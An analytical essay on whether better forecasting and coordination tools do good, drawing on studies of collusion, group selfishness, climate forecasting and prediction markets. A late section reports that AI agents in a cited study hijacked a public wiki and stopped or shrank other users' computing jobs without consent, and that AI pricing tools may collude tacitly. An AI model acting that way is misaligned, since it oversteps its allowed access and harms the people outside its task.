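Vaintrob expected institutions to have decent aims on average because people set them up to benefit somebody and rarely to hurt anybody. Vaintrob's rough sketch still had perhaps 30% of institutions doing more harm than good. A reader guessed 10%, and Vaintrob agreed that this was probably closer. Both figures are only guesses, but even at 10%, the combined effect of all institutions could be negative. For example, if nine institutions each do 1 unit of good and the tenth does 12 units of harm, the total is −3.

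Vaintrob's candidates for the tenth institution were industrial farming and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or bacterium, for example to learn what would make it spread more easily. Better tools could affect these two very differently. The scientists presumably want to prevent pandemics, so a good estimate of the risk of a leak might persuade them or their funders to stop. A chicken company already knows how its chickens live, so better information about their welfare might not change how it treats them.

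Althaus and Baumann are more concerned with individual leaders. They add sadism to the three dark traits and point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who seem to have combined several of these traits. Mild forms of the traits are common, and plenty of people flatter their bosses, but very few would kill old friends to keep power. Such people may be more common among leaders than in the general population, because they want power more and will do more to get it. Where the rule of law has collapsed, people who won't murder or betray their rivals are at a serious disadvantage. If, purely for illustration, 1 person in 100 were dangerously malevolent and such people were five times as likely as others to become head of government, about 1 head of government in 20 would be malevolent.

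It is harder to say how much of the harm comes from these leaders' personalities. Althaus and Baumann note that historians may see more signs of cruelty in leaders whose rule ended in mass death, and that political instability or extremist ideology may matter more than personality. Their best reply is that leaders with similar powers have behaved very differently. Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. 80,000 Hours also takes the danger seriously, and its *Risks from malevolent actors* treats the subject as a possible career focus. This is consistent with its guess that malice is rare, because even rare malice can be very dangerous.

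A newer essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, focuses more on belief than personality. It describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Many are unselfish and would die for the cause. The essay lists 116 events of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst killed 181 million (68%), and the essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of them. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War.

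This is good evidence that a few events cause most deaths from mass violence. It is weaker evidence about harm in general, because the essay deliberately leaves out accidental famines and pandemics, and says natural and accidental harms still exceed intentional ones today. A list of atrocities also leaves out the good that capable institutions do. The essay says deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely because of technology, and a few actors may be responsible for much of that benefit too.

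Some of the classifications are also debatable. The essay splits the Second World War into three entries. One critic objected in the comments that violence also comes from confident worldviews that seem rational and benevolent. The critic cited Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, where Western powers encouraged the killers and supported them with intelligence, and between 500,000 and a million people died.

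Fanatics are among the people least likely to give up a belief because the evidence is against it, since certainty is part of what makes someone a fanatic. So better evidence may not correct fanaticism even if, as an optimist might argue, it is a kind of error. Nazi racial theory was false, and an accurate view of the world would have undermined it, but its fanatical believers were among the people least likely to accept such a view. Fanaticism also makes Fearon's problems worse. People who regard a holy site as sacred may refuse any division of it, and their enemies may believe their threats more readily than their promises.

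For now, fanatics control few governments. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together produce about 0.5% of the world's GDP. Actors' aims therefore look better on average today than they would have in 1942. But fewer than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, so a tool that is safe to give everyone this decade may not be safe in the next.

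### ExxonMobil's climate forecasts

War and fanaticism both involve a lot of misjudgment, so a better test of the claim that harm comes from error is a case in which an actor had good forecasts and other people still suffered. The oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since its 1999 merger with Mobil) began studying global warming in the 1970s, and many of its scientists' forecasts have survived.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists for temperature projections. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers, dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models the company's scientists had built or run, typically with outside researchers.

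The researchers compared each projection with what happened from its publication to 2019, or to the last year it covered if that was earlier. They compared the projected and actual warming per decade. They also compared the warming for a given change in the Earth's energy balance, so that a bad guess about future emissions would not count against a good climate model. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between it and the observations included zero.

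By these tests, 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched independent projections within the margin of error. Wide error bars make these tests easier to pass, but Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a model's errors with those from assuming no warming. ExxonMobil's average score was 67 to 75%, so its errors were roughly a quarter to a third as large as if it had assumed no warming. Its scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

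According to Supran and colleagues, however, the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties, disparaged climate models, promoted the myth of a coming ice age and pretended not to know whether human-caused warming was detectable yet. ExxonMobil says its critics' accusations are false. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the results the "nail-in-the-coffin" of that defence. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell off fossil fuel shares. But the documents are public, so anyone can check the forecasts against measured temperatures.

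A better climate model probably would not have made ExxonMobil behave better. Its managers already had climate forecasts, including a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among them, and the company still spread doubt about climate change. Better tools might even have helped it spread doubt, for instance by predicting which messages would delay regulation.

Optimists have two good replies. First, ExxonMobil's campaign worked only to the extent that other people were misinformed, so voters and regulators with better epistemic tools would have been harder to mislead. Second, the company faced a coordination problem. If it alone had cut production, its rivals could have sold more oil, so an enforceable agreement among companies or governments would have achieved much more. Neither reply excuses the deception, but both suggest that tools could have reduced the harm without improving the company's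 values, provided they reached the right people.

We can't infer from one company how often harm comes from error, and ExxonMobil is not a typical firm. Researchers studied it because it had an unusually large collection of documents and had been active in disputing climate science. The case shows that knowledge doesn't always prevent harm, but 80,000 Hours claims only that most harmful decisions come from mistakes and missed deals. To test that claim, researchers would need to choose a broad sample of harmful decisions without regard to what the decision-makers knew, then search the records to find out what they knew.

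### Whose wellbeing counts

Many of the people ExxonMobil's products will harm are not alive yet. Someone who counted only the company's customers, workers and shareholders in the 1980s might well have given it a positive score, because it sold useful fuel and paid good wages and dividends. Counting everyone its emissions affect could make the score negative, even if the facts about the company stayed the same.

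The Effective Institutions Project, a group that works on improving the decisions of powerful institutions, accounts for this problem in its method for choosing which institutions to help. Users first choose what they mean by a better world. This could be greater wellbeing for people in the near term, measured in quality-adjusted life years, or a lower risk of events that would permanently ruin humanity's future.

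That choice can matter a great deal in laboratory research on dangerous viruses. Suppose a programme saves 10,000 lives a year but creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills a billion people. The expected deaths are also 10,000 a year, so the programme breaks even for people alive today. If the pandemic might also end civilisation, anyone who gives much weight to future generations will want to shut the programme down. Better decisions that let the laboratory do twice as much of the same work would then double the expected harm.

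Animals raise the same problem for far more ordinary businesses. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year and is arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, though it leaves these deaths out of its death toll. Suppose that each chicken a company sells brings people 1 unit of benefit and causes the chicken 20 units of suffering. The company does more good than harm only if a chicken's suffering counts for less than a twentieth as much as a person's. The same is true of a supermarket that uses better forecasts to sell more cheap chicken, and of a government whose growth policies let more people afford meat, though none of them needs to be malicious or even unusually selfish.

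Many people would reject this reasoning because they think that animals matter very little, or that most farmed animals have lives worth living. On either view, ordinary economic success still looks good. Future people are a harder case for both sides because they will inherit the carbon dioxide and perhaps dangerous viruses, but also the medicines, wealth and knowledge to deal with those problems.

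Better decisions by most hospitals, shops and town councils would probably help people alive today, though a few very harmful actors could still outweigh that benefit. Someone who gives a chicken's suffering even a tenth of the weight of a person's has much less reason to expect good from a tool that makes every business, including chicken farms, better at what it already does.

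## What happens to outsiders when a group coordinates better?

Suppose three bakeries serve a small town. Their owners want only profit, but they compete hard, so a loaf sells for the $5 it costs to make and 100 people buy one each day. Then the owners use a good negotiation aid and agree to charge $8. Thirty customers stop buying bread, and the other 70 each pay $3 more, which gives the owners a profit of $210 a day. The thirty who stop buying lose about $45 a day in total, because a loaf was worth between $5 and $8 to them. Together, the customers lose about $255 a day, which is more than the owners gain.

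When the owners competed, their pursuit of profit was good for the town, so their value alignment was positive. The agreement made it negative, even though none of them became greedier or wanted to hurt the customers. An analyst who scores a fixed list of actors and asks how a tool affects each one can easily miss this, because a coordination tool can create a new actor, such as a cartel, from members who were harmless on their own.

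### Buterin on partial coordination

Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the blockchain Ethereum, made the general argument in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) that partial coordination, in which some people work together and others are left out, can be worse than no coordination at all. He thinks that everyone coordinating with everyone is much better than "every man for himself", but that each step towards it isn't necessarily an improvement.

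His examples include lobbyists bribing politicians, citizens selling their votes, all the sellers in a market raising their prices together, and the large "miners" who process a blockchain's transactions joining forces to attack it. His first example best shows how little malice is needed. In the Second World War, citizens of Germany and Japan bravely sacrificed themselves for their countries. Many of them were unselfish towards their own side, and this made their side more dangerous to everybody else.

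Vote selling can hurt even the people who sell their votes. Suppose a policy would cost each of 1,000 voters $100, and each voter thinks their vote has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the result. Voting against the policy is then worth about $2 to each voter, so a $3 bribe is enough. If the voters have no agreement with each other to refuse, someone could buy 501 votes for about $1,500 and impose $100,000 of losses.

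Harmful agreements can be hard to recognise from the outside. Buterin imagines three sellers who would each charge between $5 and $10 if they acted independently, depending on their costs, and between $8 and $13 if they colluded. A price of $8.75 is consistent with either. The maker of a negotiation aid has the same problem telling whether five companies used it to settle a safety standard or to divide up their customers.

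Harmful coordination faces some extra obstacles. People may feel guilty about it, haggle over the spoils until the deal collapses, or fear that a partner will go to the police. Outsiders may also organise a response. Buterin notes that Ethereum's miners can easily agree on a technical change but would find it harder to agree to attack the network. These obstacles are a good reason to expect less collusion than if profit were the only consideration. However, better tools may remove some of them, since a negotiation aid could make the haggling easier and a verification aid could help conspirators check on each other.

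### Three players and a majority

Buterin uses a game to explain why such coalitions keep forming. Three players, A, B and C, start with equal shares of a $90 prize, and any two of them can take the whole prize and divide it as they like.

| Round | A | B | C | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $30 | $30 | Equal shares |
| 2 | $45 | $45 | $0 | A and B exclude C |
| 3 | $60 | $0 | $30 | C offers A a better deal |
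| 4 | $0 | $30 | $60 | B offers C a better deal |

This can go on forever. For a division to be stable, no two players may be able to gain by taking the prize together, so each pair must already have at least $90 between them:

A + B ≥ 90, A + C ≥ 90, B + C ≥ 90

Adding these up gives 2(A + B + C) ≥ 270, so the three would need at least $135. There is only $90, so every division gives some pair a reason to break it. In game theory, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on is called the core, and here the core is empty. Buterin thinks this helps explain why politics may never reach a final settlement.

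In the game, coalitions cost nothing to form. Suppose instead that two players must spend $40 on meetings, lawyers and guarantees before they can take the prize. A and B together have $60 under equal shares and would have only $50 after seizing the prize, so they leave C alone. If all three players get a negotiation tool that cuts the cost to $20, A and B can get $70 by seizing the prize, which would leave C with nothing. In general, equal shares are stable only if forming a coalition costs at least a third of the prize.

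Everyone in this example received the same tool, and nobody had worse aims than anyone else. The tool made each player better at forming a coalition, but it didn't guarantee anyone a place in the winning one.

However, the total prize is always $90, so the others gain whatever C loses, and the only waste is the cost of making the deals. Real coalitions are also more stable. A player who betrays one partner may struggle to find another, and a court or constitution can stop two people from voting themselves a third person's property. The game explains well why outsiders need some protection of this kind, but it doesn't predict how often majorities will rob minorities.

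### Groups and self-interest

The players in the majority game care only about their own money. Real people are often more generous, so it matters whether they stay generous when they decide as a group.

Experiments suggest that people usually care less about outsiders' payoffs when they decide as a group. Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts, which roughly means reasoning well and caring only about one's own payoff. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) reach a similar conclusion in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals*, a review of 25 years of research. The groups in these experiments make one joint decision, and their members have no competing financial interests.

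Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans had individuals and groups manage a resource that runs down if people take too much too early. When each had a resource to itself, groups were less short-sighted than individuals. When several users drew on the same resource, groups competed more fiercely. Discussion seems to have improved the groups' decisions in the first case but led them to treat other users worse in the second.

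Other games show roughly how large the effect is. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to split some money, and the other side either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more than individuals did, according to *Suggested further reading*, a list that accompanies Charness and Sutter's article. In the dictator game, the other side must accept whatever it is given. Three-person groups gave almost 40% less than individuals. Since a dictator doesn't have to fear rejection, this looks like greater selfishness and not just better strategy.

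Groups may behave this way because members reassure each other that it is fine to be selfish, expect the other group to be greedy, or feel that nobody will blame them personally. Experiments using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, provide evidence for all three explanations. Groups betray more often than individuals in nearly all of these studies. Morgan and Tindale found that when a single member wanted to betray the other side, the group did so more than half the time.

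The loss of personal blame may explain why Cason and Mui got a conflicting result when they tested the dictator game with pairs. Their pairs were at least as generous as individuals, but they talked face to face and collected their money at the front of the room, so everyone could see who they were. Similarly, when groups played workers choosing how much effort to give an employer, those who talked face to face chose more effort than individuals did, and those who used computer chat did not. How a tool lets group members talk may therefore affect their treatment of outsiders as much as whether it lets them talk at all.

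Groups can also learn that cooperation benefits them. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2022) had teams and individuals play series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Teams cooperated somewhat less than individuals at first, but learned faster and ended up cooperating significantly more. Once a team had switched to a cooperative strategy, it rarely switched back.

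This fits the idea that groups are better at pursuing their own interests, because betraying someone who can retaliate later is a poor strategy. It is less reassuring for outsiders who can't retaliate, such as fish downstream or future generations, because the group lacks that reason to spare them.

### Communication within and between groups

A better test of a coordination tool is to give it to some groups and not others. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) did this with one of the simplest tools, a chat window, in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*. They extended the experiment in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (2015), which covers 216 students, including 96 from the original study.

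Two groups of three competed for 30 rounds. In each round, every student received 60 francs of play money, worth $2, and chose how many to spend on the contest. A group's strength was the lowest amount any member spent. Its chance of winning was its share of the two groups' combined strength, so a group with strength 10 would beat one with strength 5 two times in three. Each member of the winning group got 60 francs, and nobody got back what they had spent.

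The spending did nothing except improve a group's chance of beating the other. If all six students spent almost nothing, each group would win half the time and each student could expect about 30 francs. If they all spent 15 francs instead, the odds would be the same but each student would be 15 francs poorer.

Without a way to talk, a student who spends more than the others in the group simply wastes money, because only the lowest amount counts. Groups can therefore settle at any common level from 0 to 15. A group that can talk can raise everyone's spending together. If its rivals have a strength of *y*, the best amount for each member to spend is

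*x* = √(60*y*) − *y*

If the rivals spend 5, the group does best by spending about 12. If the rivals respond in the same way, both sides move towards 15, the only positive level at which neither group wants to change.

The chat improved coordination within groups. When both groups had it, the amount students wasted by spending more than their group's minimum fell from 2.89 francs to 1.27. But the groups used their better coordination to compete harder against each other.

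| Who could chat | Average spending | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 11.18 | 18.82 |
| One group: those with chat | 13.99 | 22.71 |
| One group: those without chat | 11.30 | 12.01 |
| Both groups | 20.13 | 9.87 |

Payoffs almost halved when both groups could talk. Spending rose above the 15 francs that theory predicts, perhaps because the students wanted to win for its own sake. They often urged each other to compete in their chats, and groups that sent more such messages tended to spend more.

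When only one group could chat, the other group earned about 7 francs less per round than in the contest without chat. A member of the group that could chat wrote, "i bet we'd be dumb like them if we couldn't talk", but that group's own gain of about 4 francs was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Cason and colleagues also let 24 groups vote on whether to open a chat channel, which required all three members to agree. In the first vote 65 of 72 students were in favour, and in the second 68 were. After the second vote, at least one group in every competing pair had chat, although both groups would probably have earned more if neither had. Each group had a reason to want chat whatever its rival did, so the choice was a prisoner's dilemma. Groups can therefore favour a coordination tool that leaves them worse off, so its popularity with users is poor evidence that it does good.

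The original experiment also tested chat between the two competing groups, which made competition less destructive and raised payoffs. The students and the tool were of the same sort as before, but the chat now connected people who would otherwise have hurt each other.

Even this result needs care, because the contest had no outsiders for a truce to harm. If the two groups had been companies spending money on better medicines, a truce would have been bad for patients. The value of the extra effort matters too. *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* (Sutter and Strassmair, 2007) reports a different team contest in which talk within teams raised both effort and payoffs, as Cason and colleagues acknowledge. A tool that makes rival armies, lobbyists or lawyers more effective is probably more like the 60-franc contest, while a tool for rival research teams may do more good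 than harm.

### Would broad gains in cooperation help?

Optimists reply that people will be better off overall if enough of them get better at cooperating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defends a version of this view. It calls for AI researchers to build agents and tools that help people and machines cooperate, but devotes a section to how this could go wrong.

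A group that coordinates better can harm the people it excludes. Criminals can use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to trade with strangers, and bidders can collude to rig an auction. A country that becomes more united may pose a greater threat to its rivals. Some cooperation does harm by undermining useful competition, which is why students aren't allowed to share answers in exams.

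The skills people need for cooperation also help with coercion (getting something through threats or force). A negotiator who understands what the other side needs may find a deal that suits both sides or a weakness to exploit. Someone who can make promises believable can usually make threats believable too. The two are hard to separate because cooperation often relies on coercion. For example, people trust a contract with a stranger partly because a court can punish whoever breaks it.

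Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to improve welfare overall, and they offer three arguments for this.

People normally cooperate because they expect to gain from it, and harm to outsiders is a side effect. When many people get better at cooperating, their direct gains should often be larger in total than the harm to outsiders.

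This is plausible for most everyday cooperation. Neighbours who share a lawnmower or nurses who swap shifts rarely hurt anyone else much. But a side effect can be larger than the direct benefit, as it was for the bakeries' customers. The chat experiment is a more serious problem for the argument, because both groups received a tool for cooperating among themselves and both ended up poorer. The argument is much stronger for tools that help opposing groups cooperate with each other, and Dafoe and colleagues accept that it depends on the social context.

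**Gains in coercive skill cancel out.** If two chess players both take lessons, neither gains much of an advantage. Similarly, if everyone gets better at making threats, nobody should be much better off, while gains in cooperation add up. Dafoe and colleagues think even gains in destructive ability can cancel out, because of deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive so far, since leaders who have them are much more careful with each other.

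Even when two rival groups' gains from better coordination cancel out, both can end up spending more. In the chat experiment, each group's chance of winning averaged one half, but students spent 9 francs more each round to stay level. Armies and legal departments can easily waste money in the same way. The gains also cancel only if both sides get them at about the same time. Groups without a chat window did badly against rivals that had one.

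Deterrence may well have prevented some wars, but the nuclear record is only one run of history. Even if the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been about 45%. Deterrence also doesn't solve the commitment problem that Fearon described, in which a declining state attacks now because it will be weaker later.

Small cooperative units have repeatedly combined into larger ones. Single cells combined into animals, and animals into colonies. Tribes became cities and then states, and states now trade across the world. Dafoe and colleagues take this as a sign that large, inclusive cooperation tends to outcompete small groups that live off others.

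The trend towards larger units is good evidence that they are effective, but effective units aren't necessarily good for people. An empire may grow by conquering its neighbours, and large, well-organised states committed several of the worst atrocities in history. Dafoe and colleagues themselves suggest that competition between groups drove many of the steps in this trend. If so, some of the cooperation they admire developed because it helped groups defeat outsiders.

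The better reason for optimism is that a larger group leaves fewer people outside it. When two warring regions join the same country, they can settle disputes in court, and each has some say over laws that affect the other. This doesn't help animals or future generations, who remain outsiders however large the country becomes.

The hypothesis seems reasonable when cooperation spreads across groups, but weak when it spreads only within them. Most tools could encourage either kind of cooperation. A translation system, for example, can help two governments negotiate with each other or help two allies plan an attack on a third country.

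### AI agents that work for different people

AI may make harmful coordination possible without any agreement. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law arguing that companies may be more likely to collude when they let AI set their prices, even if nobody communicates.

Suppose two shops each make $100 a day at a high price. A shop that undercuts the other makes $180 a day until its rival responds, after which both make $50. If the rival takes a week to notice, undercutting brings in an extra $560, which takes more than eleven days of the price war to lose. If the rival's software matches the cut the next morning, the gain is only $80, which is lost in less than two days. Each shop can work this out on its own and keep its price high. Tools for watching and predicting a rival can therefore have the same effect as an agreement, and there may be no secret meeting for the police to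 discover.

AI agents can also harm outsiders while cooperating on a task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a swarm of agents that hijacked a public wiki while sharing the goal of solving a security task. It also cites work in which simulated companies staffed by teams of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned, much like the human groups that became better at pursuing their own interests.

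Their own experiments concern a different problem, in which agents that work for different people fail to coordinate. They compared a team in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five leading models. Users wanted different things from a shared resource, but there was usually room for a sensible compromise. These are the results for two of the models in three of the settings, for teams whose agents could message each other:

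| Setting and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget, share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Clinic appointments, share of urgent cases handled well | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |

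In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication. The shared agent included the request in the final order or booking about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The clinic's measure is useful here because it counts what happens to an outsider. The calendar was full, so an urgent patient could get a place only if a routine patient lost one. A case counted as a success only if the urgent patient was seen in time and the routine patient got a new appointment. A score that included only the urgent patients would have given full credit to agents who forgot about the patients they displaced.

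When researchers shared a computing budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once in every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because the agents freed up resources for more valuable work. A higher total score can therefore hide losses to the researchers whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

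More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could not message each other and 69.5% when they could. The agents without messaging still had the shared calendar and patient notes, which may have contained most of what they needed.

Many of the failures came from how the software worked, so these results shouldn't be treated as a simulation of human society. When agents arranged meals and trips, for example, they almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view when it ordered only 47 to 67% of the time. When the researchers reran the failed attempts, Opus 5 met the request 73% of the time if agents had to read their messages before ordering, compared with 46% if they didn't. In the clinic, clearer instructions brought teams of Opus 5 agents up to 95%, above the shared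 agent's 84%. People who miss a message or misunderstand a rule can often be corrected in the same way, but their friendships, reputations and consciences may matter more.

The experiments with students are closer to ordinary human behaviour, but strangers playing for about $21 are under less pressure than a cabinet or a board of directors and have less to fear from the law. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than their size, because groups make selfish decisions in many different games, whereas the loss from chat depends heavily on the rules of one contest.

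*Worse Together* is more direct evidence for people who hand their bookings or budgets to AI agents, because the failures would affect them. It suggests that one well-designed agent shared by everyone can work better than a separate agent for each person. But the shared agent in these tests was honest, knew every user's request and favoured nobody. Rival companies or governments may have good reason to doubt that a real shared agent would meet those conditions, especially if one of them owns it.

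## Do good actors adopt better tools first?

Even a neutral tool can do more good than harm if well-meaning people adopt it sooner or use it more. Gooen thought this often happens, and in Drescher's thread gave the example of effective altruists, who had been quicker than most other groups to adopt forecasting methods and Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability step by step as evidence comes in). If the pattern is general, the covariance between how good actors' aims are and how much they gain from a tool is positive, and a tool that anyone can use will still favour well-meaning people.

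### Why good actors might be quicker

Good actors may adopt better tools first because they have more use for the truth. A charity that wants to save lives needs to know whether its malaria programme works, whereas a company that sells useless vitamins would rather nobody tested them. But the company still wants to know how many bottles it will sell next month and whether a regulator is about to investigate. Good actors may therefore be more interested in tools that measure their effects on other people, but both the charity and the company want good forecasts of their own income.

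Drescher suggested that staffing might matter more. Using many of these tools takes expertise, and people who have it can usually find a decent job, so most of them would turn down a harmful employer even for somewhat higher pay. If a good modeller would give up $20,000 a year to avoid working for a cartel, the cartel has to pay $20,000 more than a hospital for the same work. That extra expense would hurt a small gang but be negligible for a company that makes billions. Drescher also thought the mechanism "fails frequently", because a socially skilled narcissist can persuade good people that a harmful project is a moral cause.

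Moss argued that professional networks are so siloed that a tool anyone could use may in practice spread mostly among well-intentioned people, who hear about it from each other. Moss believed that something like this was happening with Metaculus, the forecasting website. Vaintrob called this a really good point. For a new and obscure tool, this is probably the most plausible of the mechanisms, though it should weaken once newspapers start writing about the tool.

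### Reasons for doubt

Vaintrob originally found it implausible that good actors adopt better tools first. Some efficient and technologically progressive institutions seem extremely harmful, and some benign ones are slow to change. Vaintrob thought we should assume that a tool's adopters at any given time are more or less random with respect to their values, unless somebody deliberately steers the tool towards good users. This is a sensible starting assumption, but Vaintrob based it on general impressions, not on a count of adopters.

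Drescher's doubt was about incentives. Effective altruists, like every other group, may just use the tools that their goals give them an incentive to use. A trading firm loses money within days when its forecasts are bad, so it has a strong reason to improve them. A charity whose donors respond to moving stories may raise just as much money with bad forecasts as with good ones. On this account, the early adopters of forecasting tools will be the actors whose mistakes hurt them quickly, whether or not they have good aims.

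Gooen's own example, effective altruism, fits this account about as well as it fits the original claim. The movement attracts people who already like careful quantitative reasoning, so their use of such tools may have more to do with who joins than with the effects of good values. They also weren't especially early adopters. Insurers and bookmakers have priced risks for centuries, and the US intelligence community funded the contest that produced the superforecasting methods.

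### Prediction markets inside companies

Companies were also experimenting with prediction markets well before the term "effective altruism" existed. The economist Robin Hanson built probably the first corporate one in 1990, for a software project called Xanadu, where 18 people bet on questions such as whether anyone would achieve cold fusion by 1991. Siemens, Hewlett-Packard and Google followed. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) name 27 organisations that have tried them, including the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, the oil company Chevron and Goldman Sachs, but also Johnson & Johnson and Best Buy. Because the paper is about companies, its list can't show whether charities were slower, but it does show that many businesses with no particular reputation for altruism were willing to try prediction markets.

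The prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, seem to have worked reasonably well. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than those of the company's experts. The p-value was 0.104, so a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the two were equally good. Google and Koch had no formal expert forecasts, but experts had divided the possible outcomes into ranges they thought equally likely, and the market prices were more accurate than those equal odds. Google's traders were too optimistic about the company's own projects, though this bias faded as they gained experience.

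Most companies stopped using internal prediction markets anyway. According to Yagudin and colleagues, Hewlett-Packard's market appears to have ended when a collaboration with academics ended. They are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. Possible reasons are that good questions are hard to write, the software was clumsy, and a forecast that a project will be late can embarrass colleagues. The benefits may also be too small to see. If a market made decisions 20% better, managers might not notice during a short trial and would drop it. The three forecasters wrote their report for Upstart, a lending company, and advised it not to set up an internal market, with a few exceptions.

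In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), Dan Schwarz describes Prophit, a prediction market that Google opened to its employees in April 2005. About 20% of employees placed bets over the next three years, and the market covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives. One objective, to hire a senior executive, had failed six quarters in a row, and employees' bets on it were pessimistic. An executive joked at a company meeting about "the lack of brown-nosing", and the managers then changed their plans and made the hire on time.

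Prophit closed in 2011 for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. Its creators designed it for the public, but a public launch would have broken gambling laws in many US states, so Google lobbied a federal regulator for permission. After the 2008 financial crisis, however, policymakers in Washington no longer wanted to loosen regulations. Without the prospect of a public launch, the team could not get more engineers, and its members gradually left.

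Schwarz started a replacement, Gleangen, in 2020, and by late 2022 about 15,000 employees had used it. Persuading managers to use it was harder. Errors in forecasting Google's need for data centres could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the managers responsible mostly accepted that Gleangen would make their forecasts more accurate. But their bosses judged them on whether the process was transparent and easy to adjust, so better accuracy would not have benefited them much. Schwarz also showed some crowd forecasts of safety to a vice-president at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. The vice-president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions share information, but said his division was trying to restrict such sharing.

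Gleangen also ran a contest on large language models, beginning about six months before ChatGPT came out. Most of the questions were about Google's own progress, and Schwarz later concluded that executives would have preferred forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI. Forecasts about rivals are much less awkward, because no colleague is embarrassed when the crowd predicts that a competitor will miss a deadline. If other companies are similar, they will find it easier to adopt these tools for beating competitors than for discovering their own mistakes. This is a small reason to doubt that the most beneficial uses will be the ones that last.

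Schwarz now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and so stands to gain from explaining why human markets struggle. But the account openly describes Schwarz's own failures, and it matches what others saw. A former member of the Good Judgment Project writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that most of the few organisations that tried internal forecasting have given it up. Nothing in these histories suggests that a company's values led it to keep or drop its market. Managers responded to what their jobs rewarded, as Drescher's account predicts.

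### Crowd forecasts in US intelligence

The US intelligence community had as much reason as any organisation to use better forecasts. It had paid for the Good Judgment Project, and in 2010 it opened a prediction market on its own classified network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, as saying that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, and that forecasting such strategies even one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions.

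The market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but analysts hardly used them. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency decided that running a mature system was not its job, and funding ran out in 2020. The forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's contest fared even worse, since no interviewee knew of any attempt to include them in a finished report.

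Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals and asked how such projects could become permanent. They sorted the answers by the obstacles they implied, and one answer could count towards several obstacles.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
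| Lack of interest: decision-makers did not find probabilities useful | 56% |
| Perceived efficacy: people did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| The methods were not transparent | 8% |

One interviewee thought mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes. Another had assumed the market was for bored people "who did not have an actual job". Many said the market needed a powerful champion, such as a senior official who asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. The percentages are rough because they reflect the opinions of a small group that already knew about the platforms. Still, the gap between the top three obstacles and the bottom two is large and matches Schwarz's experience at Google.

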